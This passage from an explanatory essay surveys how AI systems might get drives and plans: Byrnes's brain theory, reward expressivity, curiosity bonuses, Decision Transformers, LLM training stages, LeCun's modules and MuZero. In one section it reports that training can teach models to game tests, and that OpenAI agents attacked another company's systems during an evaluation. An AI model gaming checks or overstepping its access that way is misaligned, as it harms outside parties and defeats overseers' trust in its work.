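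Byrnes also finds a contradiction in Hawkins's book. Hawkins identifies "us" with the model in the neocortex and hopes that we will overcome the old brain's urges and pursue a better future. But if the neocortex has no values, it cannot prefer that future or want to overcome anything. Byrnes thinks Hawkins assigns the motives people are proud of, such as curiosity about the universe, to the cortex, and those they are less proud of, such as hunger, to the brainstem. In Byrnes's own theory, all these motives start in the Steering Subsystem.

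Byrnes supports this with a philosophical argument. Without drives, the cortex learns only to predict its inputs, so it forms beliefs about how things are. According to a principle associated with David Hume, such beliefs alone never imply that anything ought to happen. Byrnes notes that philosophers dispute this principle. Even if it is true, it is about logical implication, so it cannot settle which part of the brain first makes something attractive.

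### Perception and motivation without a clear boundary

A different view is that the brain does not separate motivation from other functions. This view appears in an essay about neural networks on the blog Slate Star Codex, whose author called the essay uninformed speculation. The essay suggests that an engineer sees a network that recognises dogs as a tool, and expects the desire to find dogs to require a different kind of program. A biologist sees a brain made of similar cells throughout, which evolved in small steps from a few hundred neurons in a worm. Someone who understood how one part perceives might need only small changes to make another part want things.

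The essay gives several anatomical reasons. Areas for perception and areas for emotion both occur at every level of the brain. Some parts of the cortex work closely with the hypothalamus, while some very old structures, such as the superior colliculus, process vision. The frontal lobe, which is important for planning and self-control, probably evolved from areas that handled perception in fish.

It also points to similar effects in perception and choice. A grey shape looks lighter on a dark background, and a mediocre option looks better beside worse ones. Both could result from a general tendency of neurons to respond to contrast.

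Some of this evidence fits Byrnes's theory equally well. He too thinks that the brainstem processes vision and that the cortex takes part in motivation, since thoughts there become attractive or unpleasant. He compares the subsystems to connected gears in one machine and rejects the idea that they are two rival agents. But he would disagree that a perceptual system needs only small changes to produce motives, because the Steering Subsystem contains rules that learning from the senses would not provide. The many cell types in the hypothalamus and the mating and isolation circuits support this objection.

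The exact boundary between the cortex and the brainstem and hypothalamus is less certain. One reader asked Byrnes whether curiosity could arise from the organisation of the cortex, since that is where predictions fail and surprises occur. Byrnes answered that signals from the cortex certainly contribute to calculating reward. He said that if a particular connection from the cortex to the brainstem makes surprises rewarding, assigning the circuit to one region or the other is a little arbitrary. In the cases he knew of, it made more sense to count the circuit as part of the brainstem and hypothalamus.

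## Whether a machine needs motivation built in

AI developers don't have to copy animal drives. They can leave out hunger and fear, and reward things no animal has ever wanted. But some drives may be necessary, either because a learner without them would never become intelligent or because an intelligent system without them would have no reason to act.

### Three categories of drive

Byrnes sorts the drives that a future AI might have into three categories:

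- drives it needs in order to become generally intelligent, perhaps including curiosity and a tendency to pay attention to people, language and technology;
- all other human drives, such as hunger, pain, awe, sympathy and jealousy;
- new drives that programmers invent, such as a reward for increasing a bank balance or inventing a better solar cell.

Byrnes is not sure which drives are essential, but he thinks curiosity alone would be too aimless. A machine driven only by curiosity might study the shapes of clouds forever, or patterns it generated in its own memory, and never take an interest in people. Human newborns seem to avoid this because the brainstem directs their attention to faces and speech. A programmer could imitate part of this with software that detects human speech, which is easy to make today. Byrnes therefore thinks the essential drives may be far easier to build than a copy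 of the whole hypothalamus and brainstem.

He expects programmers to rely on invented drives because these are the obvious way to get a particular job done. A reward for increasing a bank balance might work well until the system became capable enough to borrow money or hack into the bank's website.

Byrnes does not consider social instincts essential to general intelligence, because people whose social instincts differ greatly all have it. High-functioning sociopaths can understand science, carry out elaborate plans and answer questions about honour correctly, though honour does not motivate them. An AI that could do everything a capable sociopath can would clearly count as generally intelligent. Byrnes also mentions people with autism or schizophrenia, and S.M., the patient without a working amygdala.

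This is a good argument that intelligence does not require ordinary sympathy or guilt. It is weaker evidence that a mind could develop without any social instincts, because none of these people lack them completely. Byrnes says that the sociopaths he has known were more interested in manipulating people than toys. They also grew up among people who talked to them, and an early interest in faces and voices probably helped them learn language. Byrnes counts that interest as a drive to pay attention rather than a social instinct, so his conclusion depends partly on how he defines a social instinct.

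A job can also require more than intelligence. An accountant who feels no obligation to be honest may be brilliant, but the employer would have to check the accounts more closely. To fully replace a trustworthy accountant, an AI would need some source of honesty besides its intelligence.

Byrnes thinks even built-in curiosity may matter only early in training. A system that already knows a lot about the world and wants to invent a better solar cell will look for new information because it has learned that this helps. A system that starts from scratch hasn't learned this yet, so something else has to make it explore.

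LLMs partly support Byrnes's view. An LLM does not choose what to read during pretraining. Developers choose human writing for it, and their selection fills the role that Byrnes gives to curiosity and to the drive to attend to people. One of his readers suggested starting with a trained language model and adding rewards afterwards, so that the system would have goals from the outset and would not need a reward for curiosity. But a learned habit of looking for information may fail in situations unlike those in training. For example, new employees often read old project files without knowing which will be useful, and a system that had never benefited from reading such files might not do so.

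### What one number can express

Silver, Singh and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in *Reward is enough* (2021) that reward maximisation could explain all of intelligence. In one of their examples, a squirrel tries to get as much food as possible. To do this well in a complicated world, it has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and keep other squirrels from stealing them. Perception, memory and social intelligence could therefore all develop because they lead to more food. Silver and colleagues contrast this with the view that each ability needs its own objective.

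In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat replied that the claim about reward maximisation is too vague to mean much. He objected that the case for it mostly repeats that known solutions are consistent with reward maximisation, and offers no specific evidence. AlphaZero is some evidence for the claim, since it learned chess strategy from a reward for winning, although it also had a designed search. But even if the claim is true, it does not explain where the reward comes from. Somebody has to write a robot's reward, whereas a squirrel's reward for food is innate.

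Sutton's older "reward hypothesis", which concerns goals rather than abilities, holds that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that whether this is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes. Researchers have worked out precise conditions under which the hypothesis holds.

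Most of this work assumes a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and action, not on what happened earlier. Some very simple tasks are impossible to express this way. Suppose a robot passes through two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. Its task is to press different colours in the two rooms, and either order is fine. Let the reward in the first room be a for red and b for blue, and in the second room c for red and d for blue. The totals are:

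| First button | Second button | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | a + d | Yes |
| Blue | Red | b + c | Yes |
| Red | Red | a + c | No |
| Blue | Blue | b + d | No |

Both acceptable totals would have to be higher than both unacceptable ones. But the two acceptable totals and the two unacceptable totals each add up to a + b + c + d, so no choice of the four numbers can work. Making later rewards count for less does not help, because it only rescales c and d.

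Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some tasks have no suitable reward function, using an example with the same structure. In another of their examples, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever direction it chooses. They also generated random tasks in small environments, typically with four situations and three actions, and in nearly every setting they tried, some had no suitable reward function. Such tasks became more common as the acceptable ways of behaving differed more from each other.

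Abel and colleagues also found an efficient method that either constructs a suitable reward function or determines that none exists. But the same task may need different reward functions in different environments, so the designer has to know where the agent will operate. This is a problem for an AI that must cope when its job changes.

The button task becomes easy if the robot remembers the first colour and the reward can depend on that memory. In the second room, the robot can then receive a reward of 1 for choosing the other colour and 0 for choosing the same one. So this limit is not a reason to give the robot more drives.

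Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over histories, and show that these preferences must meet five conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
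- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal indifference: adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed discount for that step.

If all five hold, there is a reward r and a discount γ for each possible step t, such that the value u of a history h with t added at the start is:

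u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The button task violates the last condition, because pressing red first reverses which second button is better. A fixed limit on risk can violate independence. Suppose a taxi company wants as much income as possible but allows an average risk of at most one serious crash per million trips. A slow route earns £20 at no risk, and a fast one earns £30 at a risk of two crashes per million trips, so the company must choose the slow route. Then suppose a coin flip decides whether the taxi drives at all. The fast route now has an average risk of one per million, which is allowed, and earns £15 on average, compared with £10 for the slow route. The company now prefers the fast route, even though the coin flip is the same for both routes.

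*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a single reward cannot represent goals that can't be compared or measured on one scale. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as a possible example. Silver and colleagues argued that a single number could represent a weighted combination of several objectives, but *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes that this is the better general approach.

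These results are about which goals a reward can express, not how a machine becomes intelligent. They give engineers a reason to keep some requirements, such as a strict safety limit, separate from the main reward, but they do not show that a machine needs anything like hunger or sympathy.

### Curiosity as an algorithm

An agent can't learn from a reward it never receives, even if that reward expresses the task perfectly. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb ladders, jump to a rope and avoid a moving skull before reaching the key that gives the first points. An agent that presses buttons at random almost never reaches the key, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. DeepMind's Atari system, which did better than people at many games, scored zero on this one.

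One solution is to reward the agent for being surprised. The agent learns to predict what it will see next, and its curiosity reward is the prediction error:

curiosity reward = (what it saw − what it predicted)²

The training program adds the agent's prediction error to the reward from the game. An unfamiliar room produces large errors, so the agent learns to go there. As it gets to know the room, the errors shrink and other places become more rewarding. In ordinary predictive learning, errors only adjust the model, but a curious agent also chooses its actions to find errors.

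The method fails on endless noise. Suppose a television shows random dots, each either 0 or 1. The best prediction for each dot is 0.5, so the squared error is always 0.25, however long the agent watches. A door that the agent has learned to open gives an error near zero. In simulated maze experiments, agents that could switch a television to random channels tended to stop exploring and keep changing channels.

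In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues at OpenAI introduced random network distillation, which mostly avoids this problem. They gave the agent a neural network with random weights that never changed. A second network learned to reproduce the first one's output for everything the agent saw:

curiosity reward = (second network's output − fixed network's output)²

The error is small for familiar images, because the second network has trained on similar ones, and large for new images. The agent no longer has to predict what comes next, so it doesn't matter that the next channel is random. The fixed network always gives the same output for the same image, so an agent that has seen every channel eventually stops watching. A source of entirely new images might still keep it watching.

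Burda and colleagues' agent scored more than 8,000 points on average in *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with about 4,700 for an average human player, and it occasionally completed the first level. They considered their method the first to beat the human average without watching people play or having access to the game's internal state. Once the agent had collected all the points it had learned to get, it often stayed near dangerous objects, for example by jumping back and forth over a skull. Surviving there was difficult, so it was rare in the agent's experience and remained novel.

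Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues published in 2019, explored without any reward for prediction error. It kept a list of the situations it had reached, returned to a promising one and explored from there, and it scored more than 43,000 points on average. DeepMind's Agent57 did combine rewards for novelty with rewards from the game, and learned how much weight to give each. In 2020 it became the first system to exceed the standard human score on all 57 games in a common Atari benchmark.

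Language models offered another way to make an agent explore. In 2023, Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built Voyager, an agent that played the construction game Minecraft. It prompted GPT-4 to suggest each new task, with the aim of discovering as many different things as possible. This one-sentence instruction replaced a curiosity reward, because GPT-4 had already learned a lot about Minecraft in pretraining. Pretraining also makes it easier to train LLMs with rewards. A model that sometimes solves a programming problem can learn from a reward for correct solutions, whereas a random network would never find one. On problems that the model never solves, however, it gets no reward to learn from, like the Atari agent.

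These results support Byrnes's view that a learner starting from scratch needs something to make it explore. But Go-Explore used a memory of past situations instead of a reward, and Voyager used an instruction, so a separate drive is only one way to produce the exploration it needs.

### Needs that change

Besides curiosity, an animal has needs that change by the hour, which an ordinary reward function does not represent. An agent that has learned to find food may have to learn again when it becomes thirsty. Cashin-Garbutt (2021) explains in *Equipping artificial intelligence with motivation* that one could train an agent separately for eating, drinking, playing and sleeping, but it would then have to learn about the world four times.

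Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Networks With Motivation*, solved this by giving the network its current needs as an input. The reward that the agent receives depends on how much it needs each thing:

reward = μ₁r₁ + μ₂r₂ + μ₃r₃ + μ₄r₄

Here, each r is the amount of a resource, such as water, and each μ is how much the agent currently needs it. This can describe the rats in the salt experiment. Salt normally has a μ of −1, so it is unpleasant. When the rats lack salt, μ becomes +1 and the same salt is attractive.

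The researchers tested the idea in a simulated grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms for water, food, sleep and play. Entering a room reset that need to zero, while the other three grew by 1 at every step, up to a maximum. If the maximum is high, the possible strategies compare as follows:

| Strategy | Average reward per step |
|---|---|
| Stay in one room | 0.5 |
| Move back and forth between two rooms | 1 |
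| Go round all four rooms, spending three steps in each | 3.33 |

The last figure comes from the agent's long absence from each room. The agent returns after nine steps away, so its three steps there earn rewards of 9, 0 and 1.

The researchers trained 41 networks with different maximum needs, giving each network its needs as an input. These networks found strategies that matched or came close to the best ones. In another 41 runs, the needs affected the reward in the same way, but the networks did not receive them as an input. Only one of these networks learned to go round all four rooms, although this was the best strategy in most of the runs, and 13 did worse than an agent moving at random.

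Shuvaev and colleagues then trained a single network with maximum needs from 1 to 10, giving it the current maximum as another input. When this number changed, the network switched strategies immediately, without any change to its weights. They also tested it with a maximum of 15, which was not used in training. The network went round all four rooms but waited two extra steps in one of them, which earned 3.36 per step, slightly more than the usual route.

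In another version, the need in one room could grow to 10, while the other three needs stopped at 1. The agent spent most of its time near that room and went in periodically. The researchers compared this with smoking, although they had not programmed an addiction, only a need that could grow larger than the others.

The network learned every strategy, but the researchers specified the needs, how fast they grew and what satisfied them. This supports the idea of a general learner with a small designed part. The designed part is also useful in a machine with needs of its own, such as a robot whose battery runs down. Suri argues that today's AI systems can carry out tasks but cannot yet regulate their own actions in this way. Suri also argues that machines could choose suitable actions and pursue them with suitable intensity without conscious feeling. The grid world shows a machine choosing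 suitable actions on a very small scale.

An AI office assistant may not need an equivalent of thirst. Its priorities change when a customer complains or a deadline moves, and someone can tell it about either in a message. The network's extra inputs are much like a prompt, since both change behaviour without changing weights.

### Acting without a separate drive

A system that only predicts can act purposefully if its predictions start from a desired outcome. Lili Chen, Kevin Lu and colleagues demonstrated this in 2021 with the Decision Transformer. They trained a transformer on records of earlier behaviour, some of it mediocre. Before each action, the record gave the total reward the agent received from that point on. The network learned to predict the action from this total and the situation.

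The user enters a high target score, such as 90 points. The network predicts what an agent that went on to score 90 would do, and the system takes that action. If the action earns 10 points, the software lowers the target to 80 and the network predicts the next action. The system has no value function, and the network does not maximise anything.

The method can go wrong when high rewards come from luck. Suppose one choice always gives a reward of 50, while a second gives 100 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. In the records, every reward of 100 came from the second choice. If the user asks for 100, the network will make that choice, even though its average reward is only 10. The records must also include the rewards, so somebody still has to decide what counts as a good outcome.

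In his interview with Patel, Marblestone suggests that the brain might plan in a similar way. He describes a cortex that can predict any part of its experience from any other part, including rewards. It could assume that the reward will be high and infer a plan that would lead to that reward. Planning would then need no separate mechanism, but the rewards would still come from the Steering Subsystem.

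Active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, takes this idea further by treating goals themselves as predictions. An animal expects its body temperature to be about 37 °C. If it feels cold, it can make the prediction come true by moving somewhere warm. A common version of the theory gives each plan a score, G, and the agent chooses the plan with the lowest one:

G = −E[ln P(o)] − E[information gained]

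P(o) is how strongly the agent expects to observe o, and E averages over the plan's possible outcomes. If the animal gives a normal temperature a probability of 0.9 and a dangerously low one 0.01, the normal temperature adds about 0.1 to G and the low one about 4.6. The second term makes plans attractive if the agent would learn from them, so the formula includes curiosity.

Critics of active inference have asked why an animal that avoids surprise would not stay in a dark, quiet room, where it could predict everything. Supporters answer that animals do not expect to live in dark rooms. They expect food, warmth and movement, so hunger in the dark would surprise them. This answer is consistent, but it makes the expectations serve as drives. The term ln P(o), the log probability of an observation under those expectations, has the same role as a reward, and evolution or an engineer still has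 to fix which observations the agent keeps expecting even when they do not occur. Active inference therefore removes the separate reward signal but not the need to specify what the agent wants.

A user can give an LLM a goal in words. A prompt such as "find the cheapest train to Leeds on Friday" sets a goal without anyone having to write it as a reward function, and the user can change it a minute later. The prompt can also include limits that are hard to reduce to one number. The disadvantage is that the model may interpret the words differently from the user.

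An LLM that receives no input does nothing, rather like patients with basal ganglia damage who act only when asked. But engineers can easily write software that starts the model every morning, feeds the result of each action back to it and prompts it to continue until it finishes. The model needs no urge of its own for this. An employee also notices unassigned work, which requires some idea of what the employer would want. How well an LLM does this depends on its training.

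### Where a language model's goals come from

A prompt works only because several stages of training have made the model inclined to follow it. Those stages also produce any goals the model has that the prompt does not mention.

In pretraining, a language model learns from text by people who wanted things. Representing that a house seller wants a high price, for example, helps the model predict the seller's emails. The model can then continue texts in the voice of a seller, a buyer or a fictional murderer. It has learned how people pursue many different goals, but it has no consistent goal of its own. When given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions as if it were continuing an exam.

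Developers then train the model on examples of helpful answers, so that it consistently continues as a helpful assistant. They often go on to use human preferences. People compare two answers, A and B, and a separate network called a reward model learns to give a higher score to the one they prefer. A common formula is:

P(people prefer A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 73%. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that its answers score higher. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score if the model drifts too far from its earlier behaviour, so the model keeps much of what it learned by imitation.

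A further stage of training rewards results that a computer can check, such as a correct mathematical answer or a program that passes its tests. This makes models more persistent, because trying another approach after a failure often leads to the reward. It can also teach unwanted goals. If a program can pass the tests without solving the problem, training rewards that too, and the model may learn to look for such shortcuts. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked another company's systems during a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly motivated by finding out how the test was scored.

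Developers use a reward function to adjust an LLM's weights and then remove the function, so the finished model acts without receiving any reward. Animals, by contrast, have drives such as hunger that keep operating throughout their lives. An LLM's motivation is therefore closer to habits shaped by earlier rewards. This may be enough for a system with fixed weights, but one that kept learning while in use would need a continuing signal to tell good changes from bad ones.

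One of Byrnes's readers asked whether the helpfulness of current LLMs shows that developers already know how to give AI good motives. Byrnes answered that their helpfulness is irrelevant to the brain-like AI he worries about, because LLMs work too differently. The role of imitation in LLMs partly supports this answer, since an LLM starts with habits copied from humans, including cooperation, that a system trained only on rewards would lack. But the answer also limits his argument, because a human-substitutable AI may not need a Steering Subsystem like the one he describes if imitation can supply motives well enough for its job.

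### Many training signals or a few simple ones

Marblestone thinks AI researchers have neglected training signals. In Asterisk, he says that modern AI has three main ingredients (architectures, learning rules and training signals) and that researchers have largely mastered the first two. They tend to prefer mathematically simple signals, such as the error in predicting the next word. He theorises that evolution gave the brain many specific signals, which may switch on at different stages of development, like a curriculum.

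A computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012), which he cites, shows how a simple innate signal could lead to more complicated knowledge in infants:

1. An innate detector responds when one thing makes another move.
2. The learner labels the thing that caused the movement as a probable hand, and learns what hands look like.
3. An innate face detector draws attention to the eyes of other people.
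4. People usually look at what their hands are doing, so the learner can use hands to work out where someone is looking.

An infant who can follow a parent's gaze can pay attention to the same things, which helps the infant learn words and imitate actions. Nobody has to label the examples, and the innate detectors contain no knowledge of hands or of where people are looking.

Such signals would take up little of the genome. Patel points out that a reward function can be a single line of code, so even a thousand would take little code. In his view, this helps to explain how a genome with so little information can produce an intelligent brain. LLMs and image-recognition networks learn about hands and conversations without any of these signals, but they need vastly more examples than a child sees. The hand model therefore suggests that specific signals let a system learn from fewer examples,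 but it is weaker evidence that intelligence requires them.

Marblestone accepts that LLMs may not need what he describes. Many AI researchers think a large enough model will have enough stored knowledge, and he says that if they are right, Byrnes's theory has little to offer AI safety. He also told Patel that evolution is a very simple algorithm with no foresight, and that simple algorithms may be able to produce anything if run for long enough.

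The success of next-word prediction is the strongest evidence for simple objectives. Training on one error measure produced grammar, factual knowledge and the shared workspace in Claude. Developers have since added other rewards, such as human preferences and checks of correctness, but these are still general. The same reward for correct answers can be used for both algebra and physics, whereas Marblestone imagines separate signals for faces, friendship and the taste of salt.

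Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, suggested another role for emotion when Patel interviewed him in November 2025. He described a man who no longer felt emotions after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever thought this might mean that emotions act on something like a value function. For example, a chess player who loses a piece by mistake feels at once that the move was bad, without having to finish the game.

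The comparison between emotion and a value function is plausible, and it fits Byrnes's idea that a thought needs positive valence to lead to action. But one patient is weak evidence, because the damage may have affected more than emotion. A value function in AI is a learned estimate, and AlphaZero had one without anything like feelings. The innate part in people would be the signals that train the estimate. Sutskever said he knew of no good theory of how evolution encodes high-level desires, and Marblestone thinks Byrnes has supplied one.

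Marblestone agreed with Sutskever that it is strange for LLM training not to use value functions. This is somewhat overstated, since the standard method for learning from human preferences did use one. Many developers later dropped the value function for a simpler approach, in which the model attempts the same problem several times and training compares each attempt's reward with the average. If two of eight attempts are correct, and correct attempts earn 1 and the others 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct attempts score 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below. Every step in a correct attempt gets the same credit, including the useless ones. A good value function could distinguish the useful steps from the useless ones, so the model should need much less practice on long tasks. Sutskever said that a system could do the same things without a value function, only more slowly.

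Sutskever also doubts that evolution explains most of the human advantage. According to *Ilya Sutskever on superintelligence*, a summary of the interview, he argued that people also learn mathematics and programming from little data, although evolution cannot have prepared them for either. He concluded that machine learning lacks some general principle, which he did not reveal. Marblestone could reply that people mostly learn mathematics from teachers, so innate signals for attention and imitation would help there too. That reply is weaker for someone who learns programming alone from a book, because an interest in faces is little help there and a general reward for solving the problem might be enough.

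## Planning and goal-directed control

A drive or an instruction gives an agent a goal, but the agent still has to work out how to achieve it. Goal-directed control means holding on to the goal, predicting what different actions would lead to, choosing between them, checking the result and revising the plan when something goes wrong. Someone organising a conference does all of this over several months, and looks for another hall if the first one floods a week before the opening.

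Much everyday behaviour is habitual rather than goal-directed. A habit is a learned response that no longer depends on wanting its result, such as driving towards the office on a day off. In experiments in the early 1980s, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson taught rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets repellent by following them with a drug that causes nausea. When the rats were given the lever again, without any pellets, those that had practised a great deal kept pressing because they had formed a habit. Rats that had practised only a little pressed it much less, evidently because they combined their knowledge that the lever produced pellets with their knowledge that pellets were now disgusting.

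AI researchers similarly distinguish model-based agents, which predict the effects of their actions before choosing, from model-free agents, which learn directly which actions tend to lead to reward in which situations. In his interview with Patel, Marblestone suggests that the brain does both. The basal ganglia probably learn in a model-free way and choose from a fairly small set of options, such as making a movement, letting one part of the cortex communicate with another or releasing a memory from the hippocampus. The cortex can use its world model to find plans for unfamiliar situations. Marblestone offers this only as a direction for research. Even if he is right, an AI might not need a designed planner, because a general learner could develop the ability to plan on its own.

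### LeCun's six modules

Yann LeCun has made the best-known proposal for a designed planner. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) introduces it with a comparison. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, whereas the self-driving systems of the time needed millions of labelled examples and simulated trials. LeCun's explanation is that the teenager already has a world model and knows, for example, that snow is slippery before ever driving on it. He proposed six modules:

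- The configurator prepares the other modules for the task at hand.
- The perception module estimates the current state of the world from the sensors.
- The world model fills in what perception misses and predicts future states, including the effects of possible actions.
- The cost module outputs one number for the agent's discomfort. Part of it, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired and covers things like damage to the agent or breaking a built-in rule. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic costs.
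- The actor proposes sequences of actions and looks for the one with the lowest predicted cost.
- The short-term memory stores current and predicted states together with their costs.

When a driver approaches a junction, the configurator would set perception to look for cars and signs. The world model would predict that another car might not stop, the cost module would assign a high cost to a collision, and the actor would find that slowing down lowers the expected total cost.

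In LeCun's design, engineers would write the intrinsic cost by hand, and the other modules would mostly learn their contents. The intrinsic cost resembles Byrnes's Steering Subsystem, and the critic is a value function that predicts costs instead of rewards. According to Asterisk, Byrnes also expects AI researchers to converge on model-based reinforcement learning, in a design that overlaps substantially with LeCun's.

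LeCun considers the world model the hardest part, because much of the future is unpredictable and most of it is irrelevant. A driver needs to predict what other cars will do but not how each leaf beside the road will move. His method, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), therefore turns each piece of video into a list of numbers and learns to predict the next list from the current one, rather than predicting the video itself. The model could make perfect but useless predictions by producing the same list for every video, so training is also designed to make the lists contain as much information about the video as possible. One technique keeps each number's variation above a minimum and makes the numbers as independent of each other as possible.

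Much of LeCun's design was unfinished in 2022. According to Meta AI, he still had to work out how to train the critic, how to build and train the configurator, and how to use the short-term memory. LeCun (2022) calls the full proposal a position paper that expresses his vision. The configurator is probably the most serious gap, because turning a task into settings for every other module is a large part of what goal-directed control requires.

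LeCun's published results since then mostly concern the world model. In June 2025, Meta released V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video. In one test, it was given video of people working in a kitchen and had to predict their next action one second ahead. Its top five predictions included the right action about 40% of the time, clearly better than earlier systems. In March 2026, LeCun and several colleagues presented LeWorldModel, a much smaller JEPA that could plan in simple simulated tasks by searching for actions whose predicted result looked like a picture of the goal. Neither system has a configurator or hard-wired drives. The results show that a JEPA can learn useful predictions, but they do not test whether the six modules together would make a capable planner.

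### Searching for the cheapest plan

In LeCun's design, planning is a search for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost:

choose a₁, a₂, …, a_T to minimise C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T), where s_t = M(s_{t−1}, a_t)

Here, a_t is the action at step t, M is the world model, s_t is the state it predicts, C is the cost of a state, and T is the number of steps the agent looks ahead.

Suppose an agent looks after a website that has a bug. Four complaints are waiting, and six more arrive every hour until the agent has fixed the bug. In an hour, it can either answer four complaints or fix the bug. The cost of each hour is the number of complaints waiting at the end of it. Over three hours, the sensible plans compare as follows:

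| Plan | Cost of hour 1 | Cost of hour 2 | Cost of hour 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix, answer, answer | 10 | 6 | 2 | 18 |
| Answer, answer, answer | 6 | 8 | 10 | 24 |
| Answer, fix, answer | 6 | 12 | 8 | 26 |
| Answer, answer, fix | 6 | 8 | 14 | 28 |

The agent has to look three hours ahead to see that fixing the bug first is the best plan. Over one hour, answering costs 6 and fixing costs 10. Over two hours, answering twice costs 14, while fixing and then answering costs 16.

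A good critic makes a long search unnecessary. Suppose the critic has learned that six waiting complaints and an unfixed bug lead to a further penalty of 18 over the next two hours, while ten complaints and no bug lead to a further penalty of 8. The agent can then look only one hour ahead and compare 6 + 18 = 24 with 10 + 8 = 18.

A mistaken world model can lead to a bad plan. An agent that expected only two new complaints an hour would decide to keep answering. But LeCun's agent carries out only the first action of its plan and then plans again. After an hour, it would find six complaints waiting instead of the two it had predicted, and it could correct its model and change the plan.

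Checking every sequence of actions soon becomes impossible, since ten possible actions at each of twenty steps give 10²⁰ sequences. LeCun wants to avoid this partly by making every module differentiable, so that the system can calculate how a slight change to an action would affect the total cost. It can then improve a plan in small steps, much as training improves a network's weights. He also wants the agent to plan at several levels. A cook making crêpes first decides to mix the ingredients, fry the batter and flip the crêpe, and each step becomes a subgoal for more detailed plans, down to hand movements. Detailed predictions are reliable only for a short time, so the agent uses more general ones to plan further ahead.

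### MuZero's designed planner

DeepMind's MuZero, which had to learn what AlphaZero's search took from the rules of the game, shows that a designed planner can work well with a learned model. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three learned functions:

- s = h(observations) turns what the agent has seen into an internal state.
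- (r, s′) = g(s, a) predicts the immediate reward and the next internal state after action a.
- (**p**, v) = f(s) predicts which actions look promising and how much reward will follow.

The engineers wrote a tree search that applies g repeatedly to explore imagined sequences of actions. It runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. Training compares the predictions for five steps ahead with the actual rewards, the later results and the moves the search recommended, and adjusts all three functions together.

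MuZero's internal state only has to support good predictions of reward, value and moves, so the model can leave out anything that doesn't affect them. The state doesn't have to correspond to a chessboard or a screen. MuZero reached AlphaZero's level in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. In 42 of 57 Atari games, it beat the best earlier system, which was model-free.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested how much search contributed to MuZero's performance. In Go, the trained program kept improving as they raised its search time to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, longer searches helped only a little, and MuZero played well even without searching, apparently because the network had already learned most of what search could add. But when they trained a similar network on *Ms. Pac-Man* using a standard model-free method, without search,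 it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. For this game, search seems to have mattered more during training than during play, although the experiment also changed the training objective.

LeCun's (2022) design, presented in slides for a talk, includes a "Mode-1" cycle in which perception leads to action without a search. An agent that had planned a task many times could train this cycle to imitate its plans. It would then do the task without planning, much as the practised rats acted out of habit.

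### Planning without a designed planner

A network can also learn to plan without any built-in search. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. They found patterns inside the network that represented where it would later push the boxes. These plans improved when the network had extra time to compute before its first move, and altering the patterns changed what the agent did. The network's architecture did support planning, because it included a loop that let the network process the same position several times.

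Language models plan on a small scale too. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets. Before starting the second line, the model had activated possible last words, such as "rabbit", and it then wrote a line that led up to one of them. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

Models seem to depend mostly on written reasoning for longer plans. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that without a "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before its answer, GPT-5.5 has a 50% success rate on questions that take people about three minutes. GPT-6 Astra does better, but *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* notes that the estimate is less reliable because the model scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks used. With written reasoning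 and tools, the leading models complete software tasks that take people many hours. This gap is only rough evidence, because the two sets of tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

A model can learn to write such steps through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The Chinese company DeepSeek demonstrated this in January 2025 with a model called R1-Zero. It had a pretrained language model attempt mathematical and programming problems many times, and rewarded correct answers and a simple required format, without giving it examples of good reasoning. During training, the model's solutions became longer, and it more often checked its work and went back to try another approach. Its success rate on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

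DeepSeek also tried adding a tree search like AlphaZero's and reported that it did not work well. A chess position has a few dozen legal moves, whereas a text can continue in far more ways, and DeepSeek found it hard to train a value function that could guide the search. MuZero had benefited from a designed planner, but DeepSeek's language model did better with the simpler method. This doesn't rule out that a better-designed search could work.

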